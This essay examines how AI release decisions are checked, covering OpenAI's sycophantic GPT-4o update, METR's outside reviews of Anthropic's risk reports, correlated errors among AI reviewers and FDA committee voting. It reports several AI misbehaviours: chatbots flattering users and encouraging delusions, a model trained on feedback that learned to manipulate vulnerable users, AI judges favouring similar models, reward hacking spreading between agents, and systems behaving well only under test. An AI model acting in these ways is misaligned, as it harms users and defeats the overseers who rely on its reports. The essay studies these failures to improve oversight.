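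Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Four employees said users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

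HH also did well in offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions before users see it, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though the company also checked answers on topics such as suicide and health.

Finally, experienced staff talked to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said its behavior felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, sycophancy did not explicitly come up in this testing, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

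OpenAI's account says only that "we" decided to launch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account names who made the final decision. Whoever made it, control was centralized, because users and testers supplied evidence but could not block the release.

### What the users were voting on

Users in the A/B tests were in effect judging whether they liked the replies, while OpenAI had to decide whether the model was fit for everyone. Many faults count against a model in both judgments. A model that keeps getting sums wrong, for example, is a worse product and also annoys people. But people like flattery, so it can raise a model's ratings even though it is a fault.

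*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how sycophantic replies affect people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply about it, while others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return. If we count such ratings as votes on which model is better for people, each voter may well be less than 50% likely to choose correctly.

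When most users prefer the worse version of a model, a larger A/B test makes the wrong answer look more certain. If 55% of users prefer a flattering version to a plainer one that is better for them, a majority of 1,001 independent users will pick the flattering version 99.9% of the time. The larger test measures what users like more precisely, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe.

The A/B tests were also a poor check on the training because they counted thumbs-ups, among other things, and OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups. A model that had learned to please people would tend to pass whether or not it was good for them. Choosing the best performer from several candidates made this worse by favoring the most flattering one.

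Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to change the average rating even if the update harmed them all and they all complained. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on ratings from simulated users, only 2% of whom rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize those users from hints about their personality and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else normal advice. Real users may differ from simulated ones, but in a case like this the other 98% could honestly approve of the model without knowing about the harm.

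Other people affected by a chatbot never rate it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman who says that GPT-4o encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. If her account is right, he may have been satisfied with the chatbot.

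Ratings do reveal some harms. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined users' ratings of conversations with Claude, a chatbot from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, while those in which users had acted on the AI's suggestions and regretted it got a smaller share. Users can therefore report harm they have noticed, but someone who has just adopted a delusion may give the conversation a good rating.

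### How much the testers' doubts should have counted

The testers were far fewer than the users but had better evidence. They had spent a lot of time with the model and knew OpenAI's written principles for its behavior, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. They could therefore compare how the model behaved with what OpenAI intended, whereas users mostly judged whether they enjoyed the replies.

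We can use Bayes' rule to see how much such doubts might matter. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and that such an update wins its A/B test 95% of the time, compared with 70% for a sound one. Suppose also that testers report an odd feeling about 60% of sycophantic updates and 15% of sound ones, and that for a given kind of update the two results are independent. Then:

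odds of sycophantic = (1/9) × (0.95/0.70) × (0.60/0.15) ≈ 0.6

Given the users' approval and the testers' doubts, the chance that the update is badly sycophantic is 38%. The approval raises the odds slightly, because flattering updates win approval more often, and the doubts multiply the odds by four. Withholding the update is therefore better if a wrongful release is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful pause. A short delay to run one more test would be even easier to justify, because the previous version still worked and little was lost by waiting.

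Nobody has published how often OpenAI's testers are right. If they also felt uneasy about half of all sound updates, their doubts would be weak evidence. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that odd models are common during development and that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check before release. Trusting a hunch over all of them seems risky. If any tester could veto a launch on a vague feeling, the company might block many good updates.

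Instead of launching the update or shelving it, OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt off and then tested for that. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. The testers' doubts were a good reason to finish that work before launching, even if they were too vague to justify rejecting the update permanently.

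### How the fault came to light

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. Complaints started right away, and the company spent the weekend monitoring early usage, user feedback and its own internal signals. By Sunday it had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, as a temporary fix. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so everyone was back on the older model about four days after the release finished.

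Some of the users who complained had deliberately tried to draw out bad answers, so they were not just a larger sample of the kind of people in the A/B tests. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Another, in an example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, pretended to have an eating disorder and got replies celebrating hunger. Anyone who read these exchanges could see what was wrong with them.

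Only one person has to find a fault and show it to others. Suppose one user in 10,000 would do this. A test with 1,000 users would include such a person only about 10% of the time, while a test with 100,000 almost certainly would. A larger crowd can therefore be better at finding a fault even when its majority vote is more likely to be wrong, provided the company reads individual complaints and doesn't just count ratings. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

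In this case, the public was good at noticing the error, and centralized control let OpenAI reverse it quickly. The model ran on OpenAI's servers, so once the fault was known, a central team could replace it for everyone without a vote. We do not know whether most users would have voted for the rollback, since the complaints came from the most vocal ones.

### Whether the crowd failed or the company did

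The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some support to the view that ordinary users are bad judges of AI models, and they suggest that a better survey question would not have solved the problem. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more, and often described them as "objective" or "fair" when the models had merely echoed their own views. People who have just become more confident because of flattery will find it hard to notice that the flattery was harmful.

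The users in the A/B tests correctly answered the question they were asked, whether they liked the model, but OpenAI's staff treated that answer as evidence of something else. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account of the same name, the software developer Willison (2025) says he thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks. OpenAI largely agrees, writing that it is responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

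OpenAI had received earlier warnings too. In March, executives received strange emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. That month, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published findings from a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this doesn't show that ChatGPT caused them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small, and OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months.

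The second explanation therefore fits the launch better. The company had the relevant evidence, but the decision-makers gave it too little weight. A vote among more product managers probably would not have helped, because how often people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success for the whole product team. Managers who share that goal are likely to make correlated errors about a model that people enjoy using.

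After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These changes give testers who have doubts more influence, though the company still decides. The new tests may also miss some problems, since the manipulative models trained by Williams and colleagues often scored no worse than the original model on standard sycophancy tests.

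### What the rollback did not repair

The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was also too sycophantic. It dated from late March, and OpenAI was reluctant to go back any further because GG had improved at math, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Users may have noticed the sudden change in April more easily than the milder flattery they were already used to. If so, public complaints are better for catching sharp declines than gradual ones.

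Some of the alleged harm came before the April update. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that a man sought reassurance from GPT-4o, which confirmed to him that he was Jesus Christ. The complaint dates one of his pleas for help to 28 March 2025, four weeks before HH came out. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. We can't determine from these cases how often the chatbot caused a crisis, and HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain the many crises that unfolded over months.

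Restoring an older model doesn't undo what people already believe or have done. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs at the end of the conversation. Some had ended relationships or lost money.

The pressure to please users also persisted. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less flattering, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users complained that it was cold. In October, Turley told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

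In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman. According to Fortune (2026), the state's attorney general said that they had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. Eight more states sued in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI describes the April release as an honest mistake in interpreting its evidence. If the states are right about its motives, better evidence might not have changed the decision, because the company wanted a model that kept people coming back.

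## Second opinions on a developer's risk report: outside evaluators and AI models

The testers who doubted ChatGPT's April update worked for OpenAI, but a developer can also ask outsiders to check its judgment. Anthropic does this with its risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The usual reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

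METR cannot block a release, so Anthropic keeps centralized control but gets a second opinion. That opinion is more useful if METR judges well and would not make the same mistakes as Anthropic.

### How METR estimated the pace of Anthropic's research

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic discusses the risk that AI may speed up AI research. If models help to build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company meets it if it observes or expects one year to bring as much progress as two years used to. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

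METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work with the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore checked Anthropic's records rather than running its own tests on those models.

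The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated models that the company never released by the day most employees got access, so that they could go on the same timeline as public ones. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

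Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says that gap may exist because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR thinks the pace has about doubled, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

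METR's estimate is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but weaker evidence about whether it has passed a threshold of exactly two. The estimate also mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

### "Less than two" and 1.97

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied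 a factor of 1.97.

"Less than two" correctly describes 1.97, but a reader might imagine 1.3. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public. The 1.97 estimate is so uncertain that there is a good chance the true figure is above two.

METR and Anthropic disagreed much less about the facts than about how to describe them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, read it in November and thought the threshold had been crossed by then.

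In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) examined the same section of Anthropic's February report, where the company had argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

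METR concluded that the evidence in the February report was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of newer evidence: its own evaluations suggested that the model could not do research in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. METR's agreement supports the conclusion more strongly than a second reading of the survey would have, because a misleading survey could not have affected METR's tests.

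### Whether METR would make the same mistakes

A reviewer who depends on the developer for evidence can catch bad arithmetic and overconfident wording, but not a danger that leaves no trace in that evidence. Suppose a third of serious problems leave no trace there, and a reviewer finds 80% of the rest. One reviewer then finds 53% of all serious problems, and two working independently find 64%. Adding more reviewers can never raise the total above 67%. A single reviewer who was free to look anywhere, and who found the hidden problems at the same 80% rate, would find 80% of all serious problems.

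METR's access has varied. For its October review of another section of the August report, it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes this work as relatively lightweight. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) could use the model and give it tasks. It judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks whose results can be checked, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

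Anthropic's control over the text of outside reviews has varied too. It could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. It could edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.2 evaluation, though METR signed off on the final version. In the November assessment, it could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

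Anthropic said it made these redactions to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This concern is serious because publishing a company's research methods could cause the acceleration that METR was measuring. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment, as METR acknowledges. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. A second team with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public.

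No such solution exists for evidence that METR never saw. Midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Outsiders cannot tell whether the check would have revealed a problem.

Money seems a smaller concern. Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment, but it did give METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work.

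METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR would probably have to withdraw because of these ties if it were held to the standards for financial auditors. Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

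METR has publicly criticized Anthropic several times, which a reviewer beholden to the company would be unlikely to do. It also noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. But social ties can cause correlated errors even among people who are willing to criticize. Evaluators and developers who attend the same talks and worry about the same scenarios may overlook the same danger. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This suggests that METR did not simply look for what it expected to find, though it changed its mind based on data from Anthropic.

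In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team much broader access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators got access comparable to an employee's and could publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices and on its equipment may find it hard to be operationally independent.

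Reviewers embedded in a company see more evidence but also have more opportunity to absorb the company's way of thinking. If they start to copy its interpretation of the data, the opinion-leader model applies, and their agreement adds little. It might help to rotate the reviewers, or to have some of them write down their conclusions before they hear the company's.

### What the reviews changed

The reviews changed the public record. METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report after its criticism. Without the November review, the public would not know about the 1.97 figure or the private report's more hesitant wording.

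It is harder to show that METR changed a decision. Zinner traces how Anthropic described its research pace in the prospectus for a planned share sale. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November.

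METR may have influenced this decision, since its work with Anthropic had ended on 29 October and Anthropic had to read the text before publication to redact it. But Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", whereas METR's criticism was about acceleration that Anthropic could already observe. Anthropic was also close to the threshold by its own figures, and might have declared the threshold met in November without any reviewer. Lawyers may also have influenced the decision, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus.

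Meeting the threshold has consequences under Anthropic's policy. The company plans to record critical AI development activity and to use AI to look for security threats and concerning behavior by insiders, including the AI systems themselves. In the filing, it said it was still evaluating the implications. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models. The pause also followed METR's findings, but the timing alone does not show that METR caused it.

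A reviewer without a vote can still correct errors if someone with power, such as the company's board, an investor or a legislator, reads the review. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see the unredacted assessment, and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A legislature that did this would become another decision-maker, one that does not depend on the company for access, though it would need expert help to interpret the evidence.

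### How often AI models make the same mistake

METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment. An AI model can read a risk report in minutes, so a developer could ask ten models for their opinions in one afternoon, with almost no delay. But it is harder to determine how many independent opinions the ten would amount to.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed about a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came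 from different companies and used different architectures.

This 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It can't be used as a correlation in a jury theorem, which depends on how often the models are wrong together. On a yes-or-no question, the figure would always be 100%, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to what the theorems need, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that one would expect from accuracy alone. If two models have accuracies a and b on questions with m options, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, then:

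expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(m − 1)

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 75%, their similarity is about 0.28. The researchers used the probabilities that models assign to each option, but the calculation works the same way with final answers. On yes-or-no questions, if both models are equally accurate, their similarity equals the correlation between their errors. In that case, if every pair had a similarity of 0.25, any number of models would be equivalent to at most four independent voters, by the formula in *Odds Law*.

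Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. When models graded other models' answers, they favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated less accurate models, particularly those from the judge's own company. When a judge shares a mistake with the model it is grading, the mistake looks like a correct answer. A company should expect this problem if it asks one of its models to review a risk report about another.

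The evidence has some weaknesses. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so people taking the same tests would also agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time. Errors in the answer key can also make good models look too similar. If two models truly answer 95% of questions correctly, their errors are independent, and the key is wrong on 5% of questions, then nearly all the mistakes they seem to share are errors in the key. This effect grows with accuracy, so it could explain part of the trend Goel and colleagues found, though probably not the graders' preference for similar models.

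Both studies also used models from 2025 or earlier, much weaker than the ones a developer would ask for a review now. If the trend has continued, today's best models make fewer mistakes but share more of them. Ten models from different companies might then provide only two or three independent opinions on a difficult question.

### Why a good panel usually disagrees

Independent reviewers who are only fairly accurate should disagree nearly all the time, so disagreement alone doesn't show that they are unreliable, though people often take it that way. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* simulates panels of fourteen AI advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is right on 91% of questions, but all fourteen agree on less than 1%, and at least four are wrong on 64%. A manager who trusted the panel only when it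 was unanimous would discard nearly all of its good advice.

A developer can use this to check for correlated errors. If a panel like this one were unanimous on forty questions out of a hundred, its members could not be both independent and right 70% of the time on each question. Most of the questions may have been easy, or the members may share their errors. The developer can test which explanation is right by using questions with known answers, because the unanimous verdicts will be correct if the questions were easy.

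Unanimity can even become less reassuring as a panel grows. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Each reviewer calls a safe system safe 80% of the time and an unsafe one safe 20% of the time, independently. But there is also a 2% chance of a shared fault that makes every reviewer answer "safe" whatever the truth. For instance, the system might recognize the tests and behave well only during them, or all the reviewers might have learned the same false rule in training. If all k reviewers answer "safe", then:

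odds of unsafe = (1/9) × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2ᵏ) ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.8ᵏ)

| Reviewers, all answering "safe" | Chance the system is unsafe, if a shared fault is impossible | Chance the system is unsafe, with a 2% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 11 | almost zero | 2.1% |
| 20 | almost zero | 6.6% |
| 50 | almost zero | 10% |

The first few "safe" verdicts lower the chance that the system is unsafe. After about four, each additional one mainly raises the chance that the reviewers share a fault, because at least one honest, imperfect reviewer would have dissented by then. After fifty unanimous verdicts, the chance that the system is unsafe is back at its initial 10%. *Too Good to Be True* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes the same pattern for witnesses at police line-ups. Statisticians call it the paradox of unanimity.

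A single dissent can therefore make the majority's answer more credible. If ten of the eleven reviewers answer "safe" and one answers "unsafe", the chance that the system is unsafe is below one in a million under this model, because a fault that affects every reviewer would have made the dissenter answer "safe" too. Nobody should take that number literally, since a real fault might mislead ten reviewers but not the eleventh, and then the dissenter would be right. The developer therefore still has to find out why she disagreed.

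The paradox applies only when unanimity would be surprising. If every reviewer is right 99.9% of the time, eleven of them will nearly always agree, so their agreement barely changes the probability of a shared fault. A developer therefore needs to know how accurate its reviewers are before it can interpret their agreement.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Similar training makes models err together even when they never interact. If they can see one another's work, they can also lose their independence during the review. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments on reward hacking, which is cheating on a task to get credit for it. The experiments used six frontier models and about 20,000 agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own). Vaid registered the experiment plans in advance, which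 makes it harder to pick favorable results afterwards.

Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and have its work accepted. Rejecting the teammate's work did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating kept doing so on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

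Suppose five AI reviewers of a risk report each have a 2% chance of skipping a test and reporting that the system passed it. If they work separately, the chance that a majority cheats this way is less than 0.01%. If they can see one another's work, and each honest reviewer has a 44% chance of cheating once anyone else has, the chance rises to almost 6%. Vaid did not study panels that review risk reports, so this example shows only how large the effect could be.

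A developer can more easily prevent the correlation that arises when AI reviewers see each other's answers than the correlation that comes from training on the same text. It can give each reviewer a fresh copy of the evidence and hide the others' answers until all have finished, but it can do little about what the models have already learned.

### Whether AI reviewers judge well enough

An independent reviewer is of little use without competence, and AI reviewers look stronger on competence. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a comparison by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, but a year before that round the professionals had led by 20 points.

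If a team of people and a team of bots tie, their members may still not be equally good, because a team's accuracy also depends on how correlated its members' errors are. If the bots share more errors than the people do, the average bot may be the better forecaster. And if people and bots make different mistakes, a mixed team could beat either team. This is a reason to include both human and AI reviewers in a risk review, even if the people are no more accurate.

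Forecasting also differs from reviewing a risk report because a forecaster can look for evidence anywhere, and nobody has written the question to persuade her. An AI model that sees only a developer's report cannot tell what the developer left out, and METR had the same difficulty when it worked from documents. The model would not have discovered from the public August report that the private figures implied 1.97.

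A claim that catastrophic risk is low may never be scored against an outcome the way a forecast is. Developers could instead build a track record for reviewers by planting known flaws in sample reports, such as a miscounted survey response or a conclusion stronger than its evidence, and recording who finds them. This would measure each reviewer's competence and show which reviewers miss the same flaws. Two models that always miss the same flaws should count as one reviewer, even if they come from different companies.

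## Expert panels that vote: US drug committees and the EU's AI panel

Nobody has recorded enough release decisions about AI to show how often expert panels get them right. The closest field with a long record is drug approval. A new drug, like a new AI model, may help many people and badly hurt some, and a regulator must decide on incomplete evidence. For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked committees of outside experts to vote in public on such decisions, and researchers have studied thousands of those votes. In June 2026, the European Union appointed an expert panel to advise on AI.

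### How the US drug committees work

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends its trial data to the FDA, whose staff do their own analysis. If the application is difficult or controversial, the agency can put it before an advisory committee of doctors, statisticians and other outsiders. Members read briefing documents, then attend an open meeting where they hear from the company, FDA staff and the public, discuss the evidence, and vote on questions the agency has written. The agency doesn't have to follow their recommendations but generally does, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Advisory Committees* (2024). The FDA therefore keeps centralized control, but anyone can see when it overrules its advisers.

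The agency also chooses what the committee votes on. Many questions concern approval only indirectly, such as whether a particular trial provides strong evidence that the drug works. A member could answer no and still favor approval for patients who have no other treatment. Such questions separate the factual issue from the value judgment, but they leave the agency more room to interpret the result.

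Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, proposed that advisory committees move away from "gladiator votes" and towards discussion, according to Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?*. Other FDA officials argued for keeping the votes because they make a committee's views clearer (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*). A discussion can convey doubts that a yes or no leaves out, but an agency can also find support in a long discussion for almost any decision, which is much harder to do after a unanimous vote.

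### From voting in turn to voting at once

Committee members used to vote aloud, one after another. In February 2005, a committee of 32 narrowly voted that patients should still be able to get the painkillers Bextra and Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks. *Secrecy and Publicity in Votes and Debates* (2016) recounts that ten of the members turned out to have financial ties to drug companies. The New York Times calculated that these ten had voted nine to one for each drug, and that without them both votes would have gone the other way. Two months later, the FDA asked Bextra's maker to withdraw the drug anyway.

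The ties do not prove that the ten were wrong, since companies like to hire the people who know most about a subject. The case was also not typical. In a 2006 study of conflicts of interest on the committees, Peter Lurie, head of an American consumer group, found only a "small" relationship between certain types of conflict and how members voted, according to his testimony for the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2024). Still, the painkiller vote drew attention to how the committees reached their decisions.

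In 2007, the FDA told its committees to vote simultaneously. The agency wanted to stop members from influencing one another, according to the Gray Sheet's *FDA Proposes Changes To Advisory Committee Voting Procedures*. It never considered a secret ballot. Each member now votes without seeing the others' votes, and the public then learns who voted for what. *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, by the sociologists Urfalino and Costa (2015), argues that people have underestimated the effects of voting aloud and of ending the practice. Votes were unanimous on about 45% of questions when members voted in turn, and on 26% after the change.

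### How many votes follow earlier votes

The fall in unanimity suggests that some members had been copying others, but it does not show how many. If the last five members of a committee vote the same way as the first six, they may be copying them or responding to the same strong evidence. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change in voting procedure to separate these two explanations. An earlier version, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), describes a dataset of more than ten thousand votes on drug applications, some cast in turn and some simultaneously.

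Newham and Midjord's model assumes that each question has a correct answer that nobody knows. Members share an initial belief about it, and each also forms a private assessment, which may be mistaken. Members who vote in turn can also draw conclusions from earlier votes, while those who vote simultaneously cannot. A herd vote is one that goes against the member's own assessment because of earlier votes. Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the panelists were willing to cast such a vote, and that 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes.

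The second figure is much lower because a member who is willing to follow others often agrees with them already. On a panel of eleven, 9% is one vote, but its effect can be larger because later members cannot tell a herd vote from an independent one.

To see how much herding might reduce accuracy, suppose eleven members each have a competence of 0.7 and the two answers are equally likely at first. A member who herds joins whichever side is ahead by at least two votes.

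| How the eleven members vote | Majority is right | Vote is unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 92% | 2% |
| In turn, and half of them herd | 88% | 12% |
| In turn, and all of them herd | 84% | 58% |

In the middle row, about 11% of votes are herd votes, close to the 9% that Newham and Midjord estimate. In the last row, the first two members agree 58% of the time, and when they do, the other nine add no information. Adding more members would barely help, as with voters who copy a leader.

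The 9% figure depends on the model, because nobody can observe what a panelist privately believed. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules around the same time, so it may have changed who sat on the committees as well as how they voted. And following a colleague can be sensible, as when a heart specialist defers to a statistician about a flaw in a trial. But the specialist can do this after hearing the statistician's argument, without seeing the vote.

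Simultaneous voting does not remove errors that come from shared evidence, and 26% of votes were still unanimous, far above the 2% in the table. Easy questions could account for much of the difference, but so could shared mistakes. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on a committee for heart devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once (p = 0.045, so the evidence is modest). If members were simply copying votes, the last voters would tend to join the majority instead. Perhaps the early speakers influenced the discussion and so tended to win the vote. If so, the FDA could ask members to write down their views before anyone speaks.

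### When the agency overrules a committee

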